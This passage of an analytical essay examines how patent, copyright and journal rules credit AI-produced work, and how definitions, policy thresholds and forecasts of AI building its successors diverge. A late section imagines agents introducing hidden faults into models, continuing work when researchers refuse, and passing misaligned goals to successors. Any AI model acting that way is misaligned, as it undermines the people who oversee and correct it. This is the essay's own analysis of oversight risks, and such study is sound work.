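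Thaler had also tried to change patent law by naming another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that handles patents held that only human beings can be inventors.

This left the USPTO to decide what to do about people who invent with AI. Its first answer, in February 2024, borrowed a test that courts use for human teams. As Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains, these *Pannu* factors, which take their name from a 1998 case, require each joint inventor to do three things:

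1. contribute in some significant manner to the conception of the invention or to making it work
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art

The 2024 guidance applied this test to a single person working with an AI system. In effect, it treated the AI as a collaborator that couldn't be named as an inventor but whose share of the work still counted, so a person who had contributed too little compared with the AI couldn't claim the invention. It also warned that owning or overseeing an AI system isn't enough to make someone an inventor.

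In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventorship. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* explains the objection that a test for joint inventors needs at least two possible inventors, and a person using AI is only one. The USPTO now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It still uses the *Pannu* factors when several people work on a project, but only to compare those people with each other. A person working with AI must satisfy the ordinary test of conception.

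It is unclear whether this makes patents easier or harder to get. The new test is stricter if read literally, because a lone inventor must have had the complete invention in mind, while the old test required a significant contribution. But the USPTO also says that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools. It cites an old case which held that Samuel Morse, the inventor of the telegraph, did not lose his rights by getting information from books and experts. An applicant could argue that an agent's suggestion is like something Morse read. That comparison works if the inventor combined the information into a solution, but it is weak if the agent supplied the whole solution, because Morse would not have invented the telegraph if he had found it fully described in a book.

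On the literal reading, the new training method has no inventor, so nobody can patent it. But the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. If the researcher named herself, the examiner would have no reason to ask about the agent, and the agent's role might come up only if a competitor challenged the patent years later.

### The British rule for works without an author

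Under British law, when a computer generates writing, music or art with no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. With a general-purpose AI, that person will usually be whoever entered the prompt, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Copyright in these works lasts for 50 years.

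Under this rule the researcher is probably the author of the agent's report. Her single sentence counts against her in the United States but in her favour in Britain, where section 9(3) doesn't require her to have shaped the text. Someone might argue that her employer made the necessary arrangements by providing the agent and the chips, an argument closer to the reasoning for giving a landowner part of the crop.

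The rule applies only to original works. Its drafters couldn't have foreseen that courts would come to define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, with a "personal touch" that a work without a human author can hardly have. The UK Government thinks a court would find some way to give the rule effect, but admits that nobody knows what would legally count as an original work by a machine. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, also largely untested.

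Section 9(3) was meant to encourage investment. In 1987 the minister responsible called the bill the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. Its supporters had in mind products that were expensive to generate, such as weather maps and statistical tables. Now that AI output costs very little, the case for rewarding it has weakened, and the government found minimal evidence that anyone uses the protection. In March 2026 it proposed to remove section 9(3) unless evidence of its value turns up. In an online consultation, 78% of those who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping the rule as it is, though many of them came from the creative industries and had an interest in the result.

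The rule is still in force but is likely to be removed, according to *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, a summary of the proposals by the law firm RPC. Without it, the agent's report would probably have no copyright in Britain either.

### Four criteria for a scientific paper

Scientific authorship carries no property right. The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and many journals outside medicine use them or something similar. The rules set four criteria, and an author must meet all of them. The table applies the criteria to the training-cost example, assuming the company wants to publish the agent's report as a paper.

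| ICMJE criterion | The agent | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the conception or design, or to the data or their interpretation | Yes | Doubtful, since she set only the goal |
| Drafting the work or revising it critically | Yes | No, she asked one question |
| Final approval of the version to be published | No | Yes |
| Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work | No | Yes, if she is willing |

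The ICMJE requires each author to meet all four of its authorship criteria. If an AI agent does the research and a person only approves it, the two can meet the criteria between them, but neither meets all four, so the paper has no author. The criteria are based on the assumption that whoever does the research can also vouch for it, which was always true of people, apart from the occasional author who died before publication.

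In 2023 the committee said that journals shouldn't list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. It asks human authors to disclose how they used chatbots. This settles the agent's column in the table but doesn't change the researcher's. People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements, and the committee says that general supervision of a research group is not enough for authorship. A paper that listed no author, thanked the researcher and disclosed the agent would follow the rules, but a journal would be very unlikely to print it.

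The fourth criterion requires an author only to ensure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved, which she could do by asking other people or the agent. Even an approver who understands none of the work can promise this, although her only source of answers may be the system whose work is in doubt.

The researcher could also earn her place as an author. The ICMJE says that anyone who meets the first criterion should have the chance to meet the others, so that a senior colleague can't exclude a junior one by withholding the draft. Similarly, a person could reanalyse the agent's data and rewrite its conclusions before signing. Professor Jones, who supplied the idea for a paper and criticised a language model's drafts, would qualify on this basis. The rule is useful if it pushes approvers to do more of this work, but they may change a few sentences and call it critical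 revision.

### Conferences and preprints

AI research appears mainly at conferences and on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or instead of formal review. Under arXiv's January 2023 policy, authors should not list generative AI tools as authors, should report significant use of them, and are fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they produced them.

The three leading machine-learning conferences first set quite different rules on AI-written text. ICML banned it in 2023 except as part of an experiment, and later allowed it. In its 2024 guidelines, ICLR allowed language models as an aid but not as authors, and for its 2026 conference it also required authors to disclose any use of them. In 2025, NeurIPS let authors use any tools they liked. They had to describe a language model's role if it was an important, original or non-standard part of their method, but not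 if it had only helped with editing.

By then all three held the human authors responsible for everything in a paper, but they differed in what a paper had to disclose. A paper at ICLR would have to disclose an agent that ran 300 experiments. Under the NeurIPS rule, disclosure would depend on whether the authors considered the agent part of their method or an ordinary way of working. As agents become ordinary, authors will disclose fewer of them under a rule that covers only non-standard uses.

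### Papers by AI systems

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tested how reviewers would judge papers that an AI system had produced from start to finish. Its system, the AI Scientist, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for the experiments, makes the figures and writes the paper. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the company submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it before publication, as it had promised.

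The result was weaker than the headlines suggested. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and people at Sakana had picked the three submissions from a larger set that the system generated. Sakana itself judged that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard. Still, the reviewers didn't know who had written the papers, which avoids the bias that may have affected the graders of Kirgis and colleagues' two papers. It also means that the scores can't be used to determine authorship, since they would have been the same if a person had written every word.

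Agents4Science, a conference that James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues held online in October 2025, reversed the usual rule. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, and people could join only as co-authors. AI systems reviewed the submissions, and human experts then assessed the highest-scoring ones. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

Its most useful contribution to the question of authorship was a form on which authors had to rate AI's part in four stages of the work, giving each stage one of four grades. The stages were developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing.

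| Grade | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| A | People did at least 95% |
| B | Mostly people, with help from AI |
| C | Mostly AI, with help from people |
| D | AI did more than 95% |

The researcher in the example could quickly fill this in with D for the experiments, the analysis and the writing, and probably D for the hypothesis too. The form has no line for her main contribution, which was choosing the question. It also shares a weakness with the automation levels described earlier, since nobody knows what 95% of a hypothesis is, and the people filling it in were rating their own projects. But grading each stage separately shows how much the AI did at each one, which a list of names can't show. The compulsory AI first author showed only that a team had followed the conference's rules, because even a team that had done most of the work itself would still have had to list the AI first.

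### Autonomy in mathematics

Mathematicians have an extra reason to want grades, because AI companies announce solved problems in press releases and readers can't tell whether the AI found the proof or polished it. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), by Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes rating each AI-assisted result separately on how autonomously the AI worked and how significant the mathematics is. It also proposes a "human-AI interaction card", a short record of what people asked and what the AI answered.

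Two scales are better than one here because an AI system may settle a trivial question alone, or contribute one step to a deep theorem that took people years. The card is probably more valuable than either rating, because other mathematicians could read it to see whether the decisive idea came from a prompt, which a single grade can't show. Proofs are unusually well suited to this because the whole final argument is on the page. In experimental research, the important human decision may be to distrust a result, and a record of the conversation could easily omit that decision.

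A dispute in September 2026 concerned what people had told Anthropic's AI, Claude, beforehand. According to Reuters, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

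If the group's account is right, how much Claude contributed depends on what those findings already contained. Claude could have made a real advance from them, or could have restated what its informants already partly knew. Gathering the data is one way to meet the first ICMJE criterion, so the group would have a claim to authorship regardless of who had the final idea. Scientists who share unpublished results with a colleague expect that colleague to name them, but someone who shares them with an AI system has to rely on whoever announces the result to do so. A rating of how autonomously Claude worked during the final conversation would leave out most of the human work, which came earlier.

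OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 raises the opposite problem, that too few people may be behind the work. The Next Web's headline was *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, which credits the model with the writing. arXiv would not allow that credit, because a person would have to sign each paper and take responsibility for it. If a specialist needed a week to understand each manuscript well enough to do that, all 722 would take one person about 14 years.

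Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A signature matters less for those, because readers don't have to trust anyone's word that the reasoning holds, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem the paper claims to prove. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so it matters a great deal that a person answers for them. Publishing these results under the company's name makes it clear whom to complain to, but it doesn't establish that anyone there has understood them.

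### What the rules are for

These rules have little to do with measuring contributions. Copyright is meant to encourage people to create works for the public. Millett observed that machines don't respond to economic incentives, so refusing them copyright won't make them produce less. Patents reward people for inventing things and explaining them publicly. Journals want someone who will answer letters, correct mistakes and face consequences if the data turn out to be false. An AI system can be left out for all these reasons even if it did all the work.

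Under these rules, an AI system goes unnamed whether it corrected the spelling or made the discovery, so the absence of its name is no evidence of what it did. If a foreign patent application lists a person and an AI system as joint inventors, the USPTO requires the American version to list only the person.

The names that do appear can also mislead. Suppose a company's researchers conceive 100 inventions in one year, and some years later its AI agents conceive 150 and its researchers 50. If the company applies the test of conception literally, its patents fall from 100 to 50 while its inventions double. If it lists a researcher on every invention, it has 200 patents, all naming human inventors.

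## How the choice of description changes forecasts

Patent counts change with the rule for naming inventors. Similarly, forecasts of when AI will build its own successors depend on what the forecaster counts as AI doing the building.

### One company judged by five definitions

Suppose that in one month, AI wrote 88% of the code an AI company merged. Of the 80 kinds of task the company tracks, 45 were at level 4 or 5 on Epoch AI's scale. Managers estimate that progress would fall by 60% without AI and by 70% without the technical staff. A director signed for every large training run. The table applies five definitions of "AI builds AI" to that month and to another month two years later.

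| Definition | That month | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | Yes, 88% | Yes, 99% |
| Most tasks are at level 4 or above | Yes, 45 of 80 | Yes, 76 of 80 |
| Removing the AI would cost more than removing the staff | No, 60% against 70% | Yes, 95% against 20% |
| Removing the staff would slow progress by under 25% | No, 70% | Yes, 20% |
| No human is involved | No | No, a director still signs |

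Anthropic met the code definition by May 2026 but was well short of the level definition in August, when Claude led 26% of the work. Nobody has published removal figures for Anthropic.

Most of the definitions in the table can hold without the others, so they aren't stages that every company will pass in the same order. Automation levels describe how people use AI now, while removal tests estimate what would happen if those people stopped working. A cautious company might make its engineers approve every step, which would keep most tasks at level 3 even if its agents could do nearly as well alone. Another company might let agents lead most tasks, but its work could still stop without the few people who fix what goes wrong.

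Cotra treats a loss of under 25% from removing the people as somewhat beyond parity, the point at which removing the AI would cause a larger loss. This is right if people and AI are complements. But suppose each could do nearly all of the other's work, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments anyone can run. Removing the people might then cause a 15% loss and removing the AI only a 10% loss, so a company would pass the 25% test without having reached parity.

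Only the strictest definition implies all the others. If no human is involved, AI writes all the code and works at level 5 on every task. The research would lose nothing without the staff and would stop without the AI.

That definition is also the easiest to keep from being met. Company policy or a law could require the director's signature indefinitely, even if she signs within a minute and has never refused. Dropping the rule could then satisfy the definition overnight, with no change in what the AI can do. The signature requirement would also make the AI fail the removal tests, if those are read literally, because progress would stop as soon as nobody was left to sign. Cotra's version mostly avoids this problem because only the technical staff are fired, so a director could stay to sign.

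### Forecasts and who could settle them

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast using the strictest definition. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that he put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If every leading company still required a human signature, a strict judge would have to mark the forecast wrong even if AI did all the research.

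OpenAI's goal is less strict. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is "making strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, but "less" could mean many things. The goal is also a target rather than a forecast, and a company can reach a target sooner by choosing an easier measure.

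The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its milestones by what a company would rather give up. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI for which the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". This definition covers parity with humans in programming only. The group first forecast the automated coder from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the programming tasks that models can finish, but nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

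They now prefer coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so they subtract 1, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend to the level an automated coder would need. For example, an uplift of 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which doubles to 4, for an uplift of 5.

The group's next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is harder to reach. A company would have to prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Cotra's parity test removes only the company's own staff, so a company could pass it some time before it had a superhuman AI researcher.

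Two other forecasts that people often cite here are about general AI, not AI research. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question about the "first general AI system" requires one system to pass several tests, including assembling a model car from instructions. An AI could build its successor without being able to do that. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

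| Event | Stated forecast | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A successor built with no human involvement | Clark: about 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | No named judge; the evidence would be in a company's internal records |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI's target: March 2028 | Probably OpenAI, which also judged its research intern |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues: likely in 2027 | No named judge; no company is likely to face the choice |
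| Adequacy, then parity, in AI research | Cotra, April 2026: adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later | No named judge; companies could only estimate the losses |
| First general AI system | Metaculus, July 2026: October 2032 | Metaculus, from published test results |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026: 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 | A majority of the expert panel |

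*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before METR's November report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that this AI would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The group used several methods to date the same event. Extending the trend in what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028, extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and the group's main model, restricted to runs that match METR's findings, gives February 2027. The dates differ by more than a year even with the definition fixed. The main model also deserves some suspicion, because even its most aggressive version had given a chance of under 4% to the speed-up the group now infers, and the group hasn't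 worked out why it was wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

Definitions can matter even more. Cotra warned in April that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by choosing a different definition. But definitions don't explain every disagreement. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a quite similar milestone, and their median was 2050. The experts answered before METR's report came out, and a panel might not agree that the technology had arrived until years afterward, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

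### Amdahl's law and the approver's time

If AI speeds up most of the work, the rest soon takes up most of the time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and the formula now bears his name:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If a share *p* of the original time gets *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI speeds up tenfold the work that took 90% of the time, the whole goes 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, times as fast. If people spend 5% of the original time on approval and that part doesn't get faster, the whole can't go more than 1 / 0.05, or 20, times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

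The formula depends on how long people take, not on who counts as the author. How long they take depends on whether their approval is only formal. Suppose the project in the training-cost example would have taken the researcher 800 hours by hand. Her ten minutes of approval would limit the speed-up to 4,800 times. If she instead spent a 40-hour week checking the agent's work, the limit would be 20 times. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about the AI and still get limits that differ by a factor of 240, because one expects a formal approval and the other a proper check.

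These limits apply to a single project from start to finish. A company can get more done in total by checking one project while agents work on another, or by hiring more approvers. It may also do different work once it has AI. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog dismisses the "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure for this reason. If agents run a thousand cheap experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, AI's share of the work rises a lot, but progress may increase very little.

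### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a different model to work out how much AI must help researchers if it has doubled a company's overall progress. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four but computing power grows no faster, better methods must contribute three units, so researchers have to improve their methods three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

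Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each:

rate of discovery = constant × √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, finding improvements two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She says this means each researcher gets ten days of work done each day, which is much more useful than a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way and can't do sequential steps in parallel.

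Her result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported, though she calls her own figure very uncertain. It depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. If methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast, an exponent of 0.7 would require less than four times the labour, while 0.3 would require 21 times.

The two models also give different forecasts. Under Amdahl's law, if half of the work never gets faster, the whole can never go more than twice as fast. In Cotra's model, a hundred times the labour finds improvements ten times as fast, and a million times the labour a thousand times as fast. Her warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on something like this continued growth, since under a fixed limit each better AI model would add less and less speed.

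METR's evidence doesn't clearly favour either model. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but that its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies promise in their safety policies to take stronger precautions once AI contributes enough to AI research, so they need to define "enough." Their definitions are quite different. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds in the table come from the 2025 versions of their policies.

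| Policy | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Speed |
| OpenAI, "High" | The AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Help to people |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability or speed |
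| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Replacement |

A company could cross the speed thresholds with its researchers still directing every experiment, if its AI were a good enough assistant. It could also cross Google DeepMind's automation threshold by replacing a team with agents that do the same work at the same pace and price.

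In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, while its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The company's documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra as the first such model that OpenAI has deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached High earlier. The correct date for a forecast could therefore depend on whether the question was when OpenAI would "have" such a model or when it would release one.

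### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had not reached its threshold, so it was not claiming a sustained doubling of its pace because of AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold.

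The estimates rose quickly after that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The documentation for Haiku 5.5, another Claude model, put it at 1.7 times. METR then estimated 1.9 times, and according to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. But thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

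METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the report, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

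They disagree partly because the threshold leaves several things open, including how much of the doubling AI has to cause. On METR's estimates, AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Someone who requires AI to double the pace by itself would say that Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the threshold as requiring total progress to double, with AI only a plausible cause, so she considers a pace of roughly 1.9 times close enough to say that Anthropic has crossed it.

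The baseline is another difficulty. Under the policy, it should be the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025 and, according to Infobae, warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes the acceleration look larger, but researchers already had help from AI in that period, which makes it look smaller.

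The choice of benchmarks also matters. METR used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score from many tests. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that this version and Epoch AI's own index can differ because Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. He prefers to watch Anthropic's because programming is more relevant to AI that improves AI. That makes sense, but it is hard to give a single date for a threshold when only one of the indexes has crossed it.

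Whether the figure is 1.9 or 2 may not matter much to anyone worried about the consequences. METR's own range, 1.3 to 3 times, includes both a modest speed-up and a dramatic one. But an August forecast about the threshold could now be counted as right or wrong depending on whether Anthropic or Cotra judged it.

### Whether only speed matters

One could conclude that authorship is a distraction. A dangerous model is equally dangerous whether a researcher or an agent had the decisive idea. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that phrase is, but someone who only wants to know how soon better models will arrive doesn't need an answer. The speed thresholds don't depend on authorship either. This is an advantage because a company can cross one while its AI is still mainly an assistant, as METR found at Anthropic, and a policy that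 waited for AI to become the author would have missed the acceleration.

Speed alone doesn't show what people could do if something went wrong. Two companies could both be working at twice their old pace, but at the first, researchers chose every change to the new model and can explain each one, while at the second, agents chose the changes and a director approved them. If the model turns out to have a hidden fault, the people at the first company have some idea where to look. Those at the second have to ask the agents, which may have caused the fault. If the researchers at the first company refuse to continue, the work stops. At the second, their refusal may make little difference unless someone switches the agents off.

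Lifland and colleagues' main fear depends on this difference. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human goals, and that using one with the wrong goals to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. In thezvi's summary, the goals of such systems would probably drift further with each round of development. A human author can also build something dangerous, but an error in an AI's goals is less likely to pass to its successors if people make the important choices in developing them.

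Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also puts control ahead of speed. Kahn quotes him as saying that the core challenge is to reach automated AI research in a way "that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", rather than just to reach it. He expects progress to depend increasingly on how much confidence companies have in their monitoring of AI. If companies insist on that confidence, monitoring becomes the slow 5% in Amdahl's formula. Progress may be faster if they don't, but people will understand less of it. The amount of human control therefore affects the speed, and forecasts of speed often contain an unstated assumption about how much checking companies will do.

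It therefore seems best to forecast speed and control separately. Forecasters can ignore who the author is when they estimate speed. To estimate control, they need to find out which decisions people still make and whether those people could decide differently, and a human name on the work isn't enough to show that.

### How to word a forecast question

A question about AI building AI needs to specify the task, what people may do, what the result is compared with, and who decides. The following version does this for a successor built almost entirely by AI:

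> Before 1 January 2029, will an AI company release a model that scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than all the company's earlier models, with almost no human involvement in its development? To count, people must have done nothing between the first research on the model and its final tests except set a written goal and a budget, approve or refuse training runs, and stop work for safety reasons. An outside auditor with access to the company's records decides whether the model counts.

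The task covers everything from the first ideas to the final tests. If the task were only to "train a model", a company could qualify by having an agent run an existing program. The wording allows a person to sign, so a rule requiring a signature can't keep the answer at "no" forever.

The question still has a loophole, because a person who only refuses training runs is directing the research if she refuses twenty and explains each refusal. The question could allow only unexplained refusals, or at most three refusals. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, like Cotra's 25%, but forecasters could at least all use the same one.

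The comparison here is with the company's earlier models, which rules out a trivial successor. A question about speed needs more detail, including the index, the baseline period, whether unreleased models count, how long the faster pace has to last, and whether AI has to cause all of the speedup or just most of it. If a company's pace doubled today, a 12-month average would reach only 1.5 times the old pace after six months. In a question about uplift, "ten times as productive" could mean that each person works ten times as fast or that the company has the equivalent of ten times as many people. Cotra's comparison with a team of ten shows how different those are.

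The conditions attached to a forecast also need precise wording. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is conditional on there being no "substantial deliberate slowdown", but OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, and people could disagree about whether that was substantial. A forecaster could instead say that the question is void if, for example, the three largest developers stop training new models for six months.

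Choosing the judge is the hardest part, because the company owns nearly all the evidence. Anthropic had a strong interest in how people would read METR's findings because, as Salvaggio notes, it was about to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position might want investors to believe that its AI speeds up research, and regulators to believe that the speedup isn't dangerous. Salvaggio also says METR has close ties to the industry, which is a fair concern about any judge that depends on companies for access.

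METR's arrangement with Anthropic still suggests a workable procedure. Anthropic redacted some evidence but let METR publish its main conclusions and say where the missing evidence mattered. A forecast question could depend on an auditor's published "yes" or "no" rather than on data that outsiders will never see. Its writers must also specify how it resolves if no company allows an audit. If it then resolves to "no", a forecaster who is 60% confident in the technology but expects only half of the relevant companies to allow an audit should give a probability well below 60%.
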